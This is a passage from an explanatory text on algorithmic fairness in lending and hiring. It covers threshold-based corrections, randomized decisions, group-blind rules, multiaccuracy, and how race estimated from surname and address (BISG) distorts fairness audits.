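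The lender should choose the thresholds using records of people the model wasn't trained on. A model can partly memorize its training records, which makes its scores look much better on those people than on anyone else. In an extreme case, every repayer in the training data scores above every defaulter. Many thresholds then look perfect, and the lender has no good way to choose among them. Cruz and Hardt used 60% of their census data to train the models, 20% to choose thresholds and 20% for the final test.

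With fresh data, it is also easier to set thresholds accurately than to train a whole model accurately. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed to equalize error rates this way doesn't depend on the original model's complexity, because the correction involves setting only a few numbers. With training alone, the gap between groups that remains on new people can grow with the model's complexity.

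### Eight evaluations of one tool

A September 2026 study by Narla shows what happens without some of these precautions. Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, education and a collection of benchmark data. Each evaluation used up to three types of model, for a total of 21 model-evaluation pairs.

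The main results concern demographic parity, measured as the largest difference between any two groups in how often the model makes a positive prediction. In the 14 pairs where this gap started above 20 points, the correction reduced it in 9 and increased it in 5. In the 4 pairs where it started below 5 points, the correction increased it in 3. (The health care data fell in between, and the gap shrank for two of the three models.)

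Narla also ran the tool with equalized odds and found a similar pattern. The gap in error rates shrank in 12 of the same 14 pairs, and both exceptions were random forests. The gap grew in 3 of the same 4.

#### Why some large gaps grew

Four of the five exceptions under demographic parity came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data had 1,235 people, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%, so it often has the highest or lowest rate and determines the largest gap between groups. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data reversed all four results. For example, the gap for one COMPAS model grew from 55 to 71 points with every group included, but shrank from 39 to 19 without the small groups.

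Thirty is a low minimum. If half of a group of 30 people repay and the true positive rate is 80%, the measured rate could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The Native American defendant whose group falls below the minimum also still gets a decision, even though nobody knows how well the tool works for people in that group. An agency could pool several years of records or collect more, and should report that it can't yet measure the gap for some groups.

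The fifth exception was a random forest trained on student records. It classified every student in its training data correctly, and the tool had chosen its thresholds using those same students. The gap grew from 24 points to 36. When Narla held back a quarter of the training data and used it to choose the thresholds, the gap fell to under 1 point. The same change fixed a random forest in the health care evaluation.

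Holding data back leaves the model with fewer records to learn from. For the logistic regression and gradient boosting models in those two evaluations, the correction reduced the gap by less when the thresholds came from held-out data. These models had memorized their training records less, so they benefited less.

#### Why some small gaps grew

Narla suggests measuring the initial gap before applying a correction, because a correction can create a disparity where there was almost none. This is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than the count of three out of four suggests. One of the three gaps grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The other two came from the farm loan data, where the groups were types of business rather than groups of people.

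The comparison also changed two things at once, the fairness requirement and the way thresholds were chosen. The original models used their default thresholds, while the tool chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives repayers and defaulters equal weight however many there are of each. In the farm loan data, the share of borrowers one model predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, depending on the type of business. Flagging only 2% of people leaves little room for a gap, so the growth from 0.9 to 3.1 points may have come from flagging more people rather than from the fairness requirement.

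Unprocessing would have separated the two effects. The analyst would first choose thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy with no fairness requirement, then compare them with the corrected ones. Narla acknowledges that the study lacks this comparison.

A ratio between groups can hide the same change. In the consumer loan data, a model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely to default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of people flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, including the lowest, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender should look at each group's rates before and after the correction, as well as the difference between them.

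All the models in the study used default settings, so better-tuned ones might respond differently. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. If only one of those two is counted, the correction reduced 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which is kept.

### Random seeds and repeatable tests

Narla also found that results changed between identical runs, even after she had fixed the random seed for every model. (A seed is a starting number that makes a computer produce the same sequence of random numbers each time.) ThresholdOptimizer makes some decisions at random and has a separate seed for them, which the study had not set. Setting it made every result repeatable.

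A fixed seed is right for testing but can cause problems in live use. If a lender handles one applicant at a time and resets the seed for each, every applicant gets the same "random" number. Two people with the same group and score then always get the same answer, and the error rates no longer match across groups. The lender should continue the random sequence from one applicant to the next and record the number used for each decision so that it can explain the decision later. It should also reuse that number if the person reapplies. Otherwise, someone with a 50% chance of approval could raise it to 75% by applying twice.

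### Watching for drift

Thresholds that equalize error rates today may not do so next year. The mix of applicants or the economy may change, or a vendor may retrain the model so that its scores mean something different. The gap in error rates between groups can widen while overall accuracy stays the same, so a lender that tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice.

Narla tested a cumulative-sum monitor. At each check, it adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 points to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 10. If the gap stays at 16 points, the total goes up by 5 each time and the alert comes at the third check. A gap of 31 points would trigger an alert at the first check.

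The monitor flagged nine of the 21 corrected models within two checks because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. One of these gaps had fallen from 29 to 19 points, so a before-and-after audit would have counted that correction as a success. Another five models started with small gaps, and the monitor flagged them seven or eight checks after their gaps began to widen. It never flagged the other seven.

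Narla simulated the widening by steadily moving each gap 60% of the way back to its size before the correction. The test therefore measures how fast the monitor reacts to that particular pattern, but does not measure how quickly gaps reopen in real life.

The monitor also tracked demographic parity, which a lender can measure as soon as it makes its decisions. Error rates are harder to track because the lender has to wait to see who repays, which took 18 to 24 months in the credit data from the earlier example. A lender could watch approval rates and scores in each group for early signs of change, then check the error rates as outcomes come in. If the gap has reopened, the lender can recalculate the thresholds from the newer data without retraining the model.

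### The objection to deciding by chance

Even a correction that passes all these tests may be hard to defend to the people it affects. Equalized odds often requires randomization, so two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object that the standard method gives everyone whose score falls between two thresholds the same fixed probability of approval.

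They illustrate the problem with credit scores from 0 to 100. Under the standard rule, a white applicant who scores 25 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one who scores 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. Between the thresholds, a higher score doesn't improve an applicant's chance of a loan. But an applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scores 25.

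The chances also differ by group. Black applicants between their group's two thresholds have a 97.2% chance of a loan, and no white applicant has exactly that chance, whatever their score. Small and colleagues consider this unfair in itself. They propose a requirement, equalized individual odds, that any chance of approval available to some member of one group must be available to some member of every other group.

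#### A chance that rises with the score

Their repair is to replace the fixed probability with one that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. In the simplest version, the probability follows two straight lines that meet at the score

lower threshold + (1 − p) × (upper threshold − lower threshold)

where the probability is p. Suppose the thresholds are 30 and 50 and p is 40%. The lines meet at a score of 42. Someone who scores 36 has a 20% chance, someone who scores 42 has a 40% chance, and someone who scores 46 has a 70% chance. Averaged over all the scores between the thresholds, the chance is still 40%.

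That average counts every score equally, but people aren't spread evenly across scores, so switching to a chance that rises with the score can change a group's error rates. Small and colleagues therefore search again for thresholds and a value of p that satisfy equalized odds. They also offer smoother curves to replace the straight lines. With the gentlest curve, a white applicant's chance of a loan changes by at most 2.7 percentage points per point of credit score.

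On the credit data, the white applicant who scores 49.5 becomes between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scores 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy and the gap in error rates barely change. The same is true for COMPAS scores, with defendants divided into four groups by race and sex.

The stable accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because equalized odds fixes each group's true and false positive rates, and those rates determine accuracy. Any rule that produces the same rates is equally accurate, even if it approves different people.

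There is also a hidden cost. A rising chance makes better use of the score than a fixed one, so a group that has to be brought down to a lower ROC curve needs a wider range of scores in which chance plays a part. Take a group whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each the true probability of repaying, and suppose it must have a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 29%. A fixed chance of 50% for scores between 0.30 and 0.70 achieves this. A chance that rises in a straight line has to run from about 0.15 to 0.85:

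| Score | Chance of a loan, fixed | Chance of a loan, rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 14% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 86% |

The share of the group whose decision depends on chance rises from 40% to 69%. The applicant who scores 0.65 is better off, but the one who scores 0.75 is no longer guaranteed a loan.

The repair doesn't reach every group either. In the credit data, Hispanic applicants had the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so they kept a single threshold of 30. They are the only group whose chances jump straight from zero to certainty. Individual odds are still unequal by the definition that Small and colleagues propose.

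The repair makes the randomization more sensible, but two people in the same group with the same score can still get different decisions. A lender or court that objects to any randomization would have to settle for equal opportunity, which needs little or none, or allow a gap in error rates wide enough for fixed thresholds to work.

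## Correcting decisions without group membership at test time

A lender that doesn't know applicants' groups, or may not use them, needs a group-blind rule. It can still use group membership to fit the rule if it has a sample of past applicants whose groups are recorded.

### The best group-blind rule

Suppose the lender wants equal opportunity between two groups, numbered 1 and 0. Let x stand for everything it knows about an applicant at test time, and define

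- η(x) as the chance that the applicant repays;
- η₁(x) as the chance that the applicant both repays and belongs to group 1, and η₀(x) as the same for group 0;
- p₁ as group 1's repayers as a share of all applicants, and p₀ as the same for group 0.

By the earlier calculation of expected mistakes, approving an applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η(x) − 1, which is negative if the applicant will probably default.

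Approval also affects the gap in true positive rates. It raises group 1's rate only if the applicant repays and belongs to group 1, and each such person counts for more if the group has few repayers. Approving applicants with features x therefore widens group 1's lead over group 0 in proportion to

η₁(x)/p₁ − η₀(x)/p₀

If this is negative, approval narrows the lead. The lender can put a price λ on the gap and charge each approval for what it adds. It then approves an applicant when

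2η(x) − 1 > λ × [η₁(x)/p₁ − η₀(x)/p₀]

and adjusts λ until the true positive rates match. No other rule with equal true positive rates is more accurate. For a given λ, this rule achieves the highest possible total of correct decisions minus charges, and the charges add up to zero under any rule that gives both groups the same rate. A more accurate rule with equal rates would therefore have a higher total, which is impossible.

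*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) derived rules of this kind, in which the threshold varies from person to person. For demographic parity, the correction depends only on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. For equal opportunity, the lender also multiplies the correction by the applicant's chance of repaying, because only repayers count toward the true positive rate.

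If x includes group membership, either η₁(x) or η₀(x) is zero and the other equals η(x). The rule then simplifies to one threshold per group:

- approve people in group 1 if η(x) > 1 / (2 − λ/p₁);
- approve people in group 0 if η(x) > 1 / (2 + λ/p₀).

These are the thresholds from the earlier calculation with bonuses and penalties, where λ was the size of the bonus.

Without group membership, the lender has to use probabilities. Let r(x) be the chance that a repayer with features x belongs to group 1. The expression in brackets becomes

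η(x) × [r(x)/p₁ − (1 − r(x))/p₀]

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the group-aware and group-blind rules. Apart from the information used to estimate the chance of repaying, they differ only in that the group-blind rule uses r(x) where the group-aware rule uses a 1 or a 0 for known membership. So the best group-blind rule infers membership from the features. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions because one has features more typical of group 1.

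### What the lender loses if it has only a score

The earlier groups H and L show how much worse this inference can make decisions when the features are poor. In H, 88.1% of people repay, compared with 11.9% in L. Suppose the lender knows only an applicant's score.

A high score suggests that the applicant will repay, but it also suggests that the applicant belongs to H. In this example, the two probabilities happen to be equal at every score. The true positive rates match when λ is about 0.45, which leads to these decisions:

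| Score | Chance of repaying (and of belonging to H) | Correct decisions added by approval | Charge for approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 4.7% | −0.91 | −0.34 | Refuse |
| −1 | 11.9% | −0.76 | −0.78 | Approve |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.00 | −1.63 | Approve |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.85 | Approve |
| 3.5 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.01 | Refuse |

The lender approves only people who score between about −1.01 and 3.01. To equalize the true positive rates, it has to refuse some of H's repayers. It refuses the highest scorers, who are almost certain to repay, because they are also almost certain to belong to H, so it can refuse them without also refusing repayers in L. The upper cutoff denies loans to about 14% of H.

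| Rule | True positive rates in H and L | False positive rates in H and L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 97.7% and 50.0% | 50.0% and 2.3% | 92.0% |
| Equal opportunity, membership known | 84.1% and 84.1% | 15.9% and 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Equal opportunity, membership unknown | 84.2% and 84.2% | 84.2% and 16.1% | 80.0% |

Accuracy falls another four points when the lender doesn't know group membership, and nearly all of the loss is in H. The lender now approves 84% of H's repayers and 84% of H's defaulters, so its decisions within H are unrelated to who repays. Accuracy in H is 76.1%, compared with 88.1% if the lender approved everyone in the group. Results in L are almost the same as when the lender knows membership.

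If the lender promises that a higher score will never hurt an applicant, it can equalize the two groups' approval rates among repayers only by ignoring the scores. H's repayers score two points higher than L's on average, with the same spread, so any preference for higher scores helps H's repayers more. Giving every applicant the same chance of a loan would equalize the rates, but the lender's decisions would be 50% accurate.

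A better option is to accept a gap. If the lender lowers its single threshold from 0 to −1, the gap in true positive rates falls from 48 points to 16 and accuracy is still 87.0%. If the lender knew group membership, the best rule with the same gap would be 89.2% accurate. Closing the last 16 points lowers accuracy by another seven points, and the lender has to turn away its best applicants only at this stage. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that the accuracy lost by closing each further point never decreases as the gap shrinks, for equal opportunity and several similar criteria.

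Better features would reduce the loss. If the lender also knew what language applicants speak at home, and this revealed their group, it could go back to thresholds of 1 and −1 and an accuracy of 84.1%. It would then make the same decisions as a lender that used group membership as an input, without using it itself.

### Hiring by hair length

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley objected to this kind of indirect correction in 2018. They studied "disparate learning processes", in which a developer uses group membership during training, but not at test time, to bring groups' rates of favorable decisions closer together. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a model trained this way can reach parity between men and women by giving weight to an irrelevant feature such as hair length.

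A hypothetical employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Within each sex, hair length is unrelated to experience, but 90% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair.

| Experience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 100 | 420 |
| 3 to 5 years | 200 | 200 |
| 5 to 7 years | 200 | 200 |
| Over 7 years | 500 | 180 |

If the employer hires everyone with at least five years of experience, it hires 700 men and 380 women. Suppose it wants demographic parity but cannot use applicants' sex in its decisions. It could require three years of experience from people with long hair and seven from people with short hair. It would then hire 540 men and 540 women, the same total as before.

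Most of the changes are the ones the employer intended. It hires 180 long-haired women with three to five years of experience and turns away 180 short-haired men with five to seven. But although the policy is meant to help women, the employer also turns away 20 women with five to seven years of experience because they have short hair, and hires 20 less experienced men because they have long hair.

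If the employer could use sex openly, it could hire the 540 most experienced men and the 540 most experienced women. It would then hire every woman with more than five years of experience and no man with less. The hiring rates would be just as equal, and the people it hired would be more experienced.

Lipton and colleagues proved general versions of these points. When other features correlate with group membership, a disparate learning process indirectly treats the groups differently, which withholding membership was supposed to prevent. When those features only partly predict membership, it also discriminates between members of the same group, as with the short-haired women. It also generally gives up more accuracy than necessary for a given degree of parity. After comparing these methods with group thresholds on several real datasets, they concluded that an organization that wants parity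 should openly treat groups differently.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* adds that such a model can make the original injustice worse once people respond to it. In the hiring example, women would have a reason to keep their hair long, and the employer would be rewarding conformity to a stereotype unrelated to the job.

This is a strong argument for group thresholds when an organization is free to use them. It is less useful to an organization that has no record of its applicants' groups or is not allowed to use it, since the only alternative may be to leave the gap alone. The harm also depends on which features the model uses. Giving more weight to a relevant qualification common in the disadvantaged group is much easier to defend than relying on hair length to predict job performance.

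### Methods for finding the rule

To apply the best group-blind rule, a lender has to estimate η(x), η₁(x) and η₀(x). It usually already has a model for η(x). To estimate the other two, it can train a second model on past applicants to predict group and outcome together, which with two groups means four possible combinations.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, choose which of the model's ordinary decisions to reverse. They give each decision a "bias score", which is how much reversing it would narrow the gap, divided by how much it would reduce accuracy. The lender reverses the decisions with the highest scores until the gap is small enough.

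In the example with H and L, refusing people who score 3.5 narrows the gap by 2.25 points for every point of accuracy lost. Approving people who score −1 narrows it by 2.27, and refusing people who score 2 would narrow it by only 1.96. The cutoff is 2.23, so the lender reverses the first two decisions and keeps the third. The formula with λ gives the same decisions, since the cutoff is 1/λ.

Equalized odds needs two bias scores per person, one for each error rate, and the lender reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two is high enough. To find the weights, Chen and colleagues plot the scores of a sample of people and try every straight line through two of the points, which is 499,500 lines for 1,000 people. On simulated data, some decisions that they reversed to bring the gap in error rates down to 15 percentage points were no longer reversed when they tightened the limit to 1 percentage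 point, so no single number can rank decisions by how unfair they are under equalized odds.

They tested the method on income data, COMPAS and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It did better than methods that build fairness into training, and about as well as post-processing methods that use group membership at test time. This result may differ from the four-point loss for H and L because that lender knew only one number about each person. A photograph of a face contains far more information about a person's sex, so withholding their recorded sex may make little difference.

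Xian and Zhao point out that the search for weights takes exponentially longer as the number of requirements grows. Their linear program avoids this. In the group-blind version, an applicant's bonus is an average of the bonuses for each group, weighted by the applicant's predicted chance of belonging to that group. They tested this version with models ranging from logistic regression to BERT, a language model, and found it effective compared with existing methods, especially on larger problems. The remaining gap depends on how good the predictions of group membership are. Correcting the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies can help the lender reduce it.

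Zeng and colleagues derive the best rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about designing the most sensitive test with a given rate of false alarms. They use their formulas to correct a classifier in three ways. A developer can resample the training data to change the number of people in each combination of group and outcome, weight mistakes differently during training, or adjust the decisions afterwards. Their theory also covers cases where group membership is unavailable at test time.

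An organization may care about several attributes at once, such as race and sex. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) treats each combination of attributes, such as Asian women, as its own group. With four racial categories and two sexes, the correction is a weighted sum of eight membership probabilities. Equalizing rates across all eight groups also controls the gaps between races and between sexes, but controlling only those gaps can leave the eight groups with unequal rates.

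#### Guessing a group is not enough

One shortcut is to guess each applicant's group and apply that group's threshold. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, studied this shortcut for models that predict a number and found that it generally fails to achieve demographic parity.

Guessing group membership from scores fails for H and L too. A lender that guesses H for people with positive scores and L for people with negative scores is right for 92% of people. But half of L's repayers have positive scores, so they face H's stricter threshold. The true positive rates are 86% for H and 50% for L, a gap of 36 points, and accuracy is 81.9%. Lowering the single threshold to −1 gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy.

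### Improving the score instead

Some gaps in error rates exist because the model predicts badly for one group, and improving that group's predictions can narrow them without making predictions worse for others. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes a post-processing method for doing this that needs no group labels, even to fit the correction.

The method trains a second model, the auditor, on a small sample of people whose outcomes are known. The auditor detects patterns in the original model's mistakes. If predictions for a subgroup are too high on average, the method lowers them, and if they are too low, it raises them. It repeats the audit on the new predictions until the auditor finds no pattern larger than a chosen limit. The final predictions are "multiaccurate", meaning they are about right on average for every subgroup the auditor can identify.

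Kim and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They trained the model on CelebA, where it was 98.4% accurate. They then audited it with 855 photographs from a set more evenly balanced by sex and skin tone, and tested it on another 415. The auditor was not given anyone's skin tone.

| | Error before | Error after | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
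| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The improvement for darker-skinned women is large, though the test set included only about 89 of them. Retraining the last two layers of the model on the same 855 photographs worked better, but it requires access to the model's internals. When Kim and colleagues had fewer photographs to audit with, the advantage of retraining shrank, and multiaccuracy sometimes performed better.

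The auditor found the groups by itself. In the first round, the photographs where it detected the most bias were all of women. In the second, after one correction, these photographs were all of darker-skinned women. The result also depended on which features the auditor used. When Kim and colleagues gave it the original model's internal features, which may carry less information about skin color, the error for darker-skinned women fell only to between 13.6% and 17.0%.

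Kim and colleagues also prove a "do no harm" guarantee, but it still lets a group's error rise to three times its original level, plus an amount that depends on the settings. In a test on a second set of photographs, women's error fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, while men's rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. The overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%.

Multiaccuracy is not designed to equalize error rates, and the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was still almost 12 points. It would do nothing for H and L. Their scores already give the correct chance of repaying in both groups, so the auditor would find no mistakes to fix, and the 48-point gap would remain. A lender could sensibly try multiaccuracy first, to correct any part of the gap that comes from bad predictions, and then decide whether to give up accuracy to close the rest.

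### Averaging over both groups

Some models take group membership as an input. *CAFP* proposes running such a model twice for each person, once with each group as the input, and averaging the two scores. This does not require knowing the person's real group or fitting anything further.

In nine tests across three datasets and three types of model, averaging reduced the gap in favorable decisions by up to 38% and the average gap in error rates by up to 45%. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

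Averaging removes the model's direct use of group membership but keeps the information in the other features. The scores of H and L could come from either of the two situations described earlier, and averaging helps in only one of them. If the best score combines group membership with financial activity, averaging leaves a score based on financial activity alone. With a threshold of 0.5 on that score, the lender approves 84.1% of repayers and 15.9% of defaulters in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds.

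If the best score depends only on wealth, the model gives the same score whichever group the lender enters, so averaging the scores leaves the whole gap in place.

*CAFP* proves that averaging achieves demographic parity if the other features are unrelated to group, but acknowledges that this is not true of the datasets it uses. It also states that averaging does not guarantee equalized odds, but it limits how far apart the groups' average scores can remain, both among repayers and among defaulters. The gap is at most half the average amount by which a person's score changes when the lender switches their group.

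This limit can fail when features differ between groups. In the wealth example, no score changes, so the limit is zero, yet repayers average 0.93 in H and 0.50 in L. A lender should measure the gap after averaging instead of relying on the limit.

### Group thresholds by another route

A model that never receives group membership can still apply something close to group thresholds. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that cannot be made fairer without becoming worse for the decision maker, or vice versa. They proved that when any rule is allowed, including group-aware ones, every rule on the frontier applies, for each group, a threshold to the chance of the favorable outcome.

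The proof shows that only a threshold rule can't be improved by trading decisions within a group. If a lender approves some people and refuses others in the same group who are more likely to repay, it can usually shift approvals to the more likely repayers. It can then earn more while keeping the group's average benefit, and therefore the measure of fairness, unchanged.

The threshold can be a maximum instead of a minimum. Wilms and Heitz simulated a decision that helps people with the favorable outcome and harms everyone else, like a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. They measured fairness by the gap in average benefit between groups. Over most of the frontier, the best rule for the decision maker treated the people most likely to benefit in one group and those least likely to benefit in the other. This is an extreme form of levelling down,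 and it can happen even when group membership is known.

The theorem covers fairness measures that compare one rate or one average benefit between groups. It does not cover equalized odds, which compares two.

Wilms and Heitz then tested a training method by Liu and Vicente that balances accuracy against the gap in favorable decisions. They applied it to income data without group membership, sorted people by their estimated chance of a high income, and compared the two groups' decisions at each level. When the method had reduced the gap to 5 points, people with the same estimated chance got different decisions depending on their group. It looked as if one group had a lower threshold than the other, though neither threshold was sharp.

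Explicit group thresholds were more accurate at the same gap. But they were also more accurate when neither approach corrected for fairness, so the missing group information wasn't the only cause of the difference.

Wilms and Heitz call this single example anecdotal, though they expect other methods to behave the same way. The formula for the best group-blind rule gives a reason to agree with them, at least when the features reveal membership well. When they don't, the decisions can be quite different. For example, the lender that had only a score for H and L gave everyone with the same score the same decision, regardless of group.

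Direct discrimination roughly means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as opposed to applying a neutral rule that happens to disadvantage their group. Wilms and Heitz ask whether, if separate thresholds for men and women count as direct discrimination, a model that reproduces them through other features counts too. An auditor can't tell from the model's list of inputs whether it reproduces the thresholds, because sex isn't on the list. The auditor would have to repeat Wilms and Heitz's comparison, using people whose sex is on record, to see whether men and women with the same estimated chance get the same decision.

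## Using estimated group membership

Many organizations have no reliable record of which groups people belong to. Often they never asked, and some are not allowed to. US lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not collect applicants' race, according to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Some people decline to answer, and others find that none of the options on the form fits them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) cites research in which patients hesitated to tell health plans their race for fear of discrimination. Some organizations also prefer not to store people's race or religion because the records could leak.

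An organization in this position can estimate membership from what it does know, such as names and addresses. How accurate the estimates need to be depends on whether it wants to

- measure a gap between groups;
- fit group thresholds for people whose group it will know at test time;
- decide which threshold applies to a new applicant.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers developed it to study disparities in health care, and the CFPB later used it in an investigation of auto loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. It has four steps:

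1. Look up the applicant's surname in census tables to find what share of the people with that name belong to each group.
2. For each group, find the share of its national population that lives in the applicant's area.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Here is an invented example for a country with three groups:

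| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Residents of the area | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| National population | 40 million | 200 million | 60 million |
| Residents per million of the group | 15 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Surname share × residents per million | 4.5 | 0.975 | 0.083 |
| Probability | 81% | 17.5% | 1.5% |

The surname alone suggests that the applicant is white, but the address outweighs it. If the same applicant lived in an area with 50 Black, 900 white and 50 Hispanic residents, the probability that they are Black would be 11%.

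The multiplication assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near one another. The surname tables also leave out names with fewer than 100 bearers, and for people with unlisted names, BISG can use only the address. In a sample of about two million voters in North Carolina and Florida, *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that 12.3% had an unlisted surname.

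### How often the estimates are wrong

Most US states don't ask voters their race, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes, but a few Southern states do. Researchers can use those states' records to check the estimates. Two recent studies tested a version of BISG that also uses first names and assigned each voter to the most probable group. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used six states with more than 38 million voters. Xin and colleagues used 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. The table shows the share of each group that the method labeled correctly:

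| | Six states, women | Six states, men | North Carolina, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% | 79% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% | 65% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% | 57% |

The North Carolina study located people by ZIP code, while the six-state study used census blocks, which are much smaller. This may explain some of the difference for Black voters. In North Carolina, the method labeled 32% of Black voters white. The 74% accuracy that Xin and colleagues report for the Black category is the share of people labeled Black who are Black, so it doesn't measure how many Black voters the method misses. The method correctly classified 13% of voters whose own answer fell outside the four main groups.

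Marriage explains many of the errors about Asian and Hispanic women. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, this method can mislabel her as a member of his group. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using their earlier surname instead of their current one raised the share of Hispanic women labeled correctly from 11% to 51%, and of Asian women from 14% to 40%.

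The errors can also correlate with income. *STRATA* (2025) cites work by Argyle and Barber showing that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as white. This matters for credit because those people probably also have higher scores than others in their group.

### Measuring a gap

An auditor measuring a gap between groups doesn't need to be right about any particular person's group, but even random errors in group membership make the gap look smaller. In the earlier example, a single threshold of 0 approved 97.7% of repayers in group H and 50% in group L. Suppose the auditor has the wrong group on file for a random 20% of people. Only 12% of all repayers belong to L, so misfiled members of H make up 65% of the repayers recorded as L. The auditor would measure approval rates of 96.2% for H and 81.0% for L, a gap of 15 points instead of 48.

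When errors in group labels are related to the decision, the gap can look larger instead. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighborhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighborhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%. The measured gap is 100 points instead of 40 because the auditor has counted everyone approved as advantaged and everyone rejected as disadvantaged.

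Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly instead of turning them into labels. Each person in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged group and 0.3 of a member of the other. In the example this gives exactly the right answer, because everyone in a neighborhood gets the same decision. But the method assigns both groups within a neighborhood the same average approval rate, so it understates the gap if lenders favor the advantaged group within neighborhoods and overstates it if they favor the disadvantaged group.

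They tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications for which applicants had reported their race, estimating race from location alone. Using labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unlabeled.

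Using estimated race can overstate the disparity for one group and understate it for another in the same dataset. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters, and $3.55 higher for Hispanic voters. With estimated race, the differences were $3.42 and $3.32. Estimated race mixed the groups together, which pulled both estimates toward zero. Errors that varied with the racial makeup and income of each ZIP code had the opposite effect, and for Black voters this effect was larger.

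#### When the data allow many answers

Kallus and colleagues proved that an auditor usually can't determine the size of the gap from the data. The auditor typically has one dataset with surnames, addresses and decisions, and another with surnames, addresses and race. Neither dataset shows how race relates to decisions among people who share a surname and address.

Suppose 70 white and 30 Black people from one ZIP code apply for loans, and the lender approves 60 of the 100. The approved applicants could include anywhere from none to all of the Black applicants. If they include none, the approval rates are 86% for white applicants and 0% for Black applicants. If they include all 30, the rates are 43% and 100%. The auditor's data fit both cases, and more records of the same kind wouldn't rule out either. The auditor can determine the gap only if surname and address perfectly predict either race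 or the decision and outcome, or by making a further assumption, such as that neighbors of different races get loans equally often.

Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data. For a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as the proxies for race, every range was wide and included zero, so an auditor couldn't have told which group lenders approved more often. (The data had no surnames, so this wasn't a test of BISG.) Better proxies can give a useful answer. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the proxies were genes related to both race and the right dose. The range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing model was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

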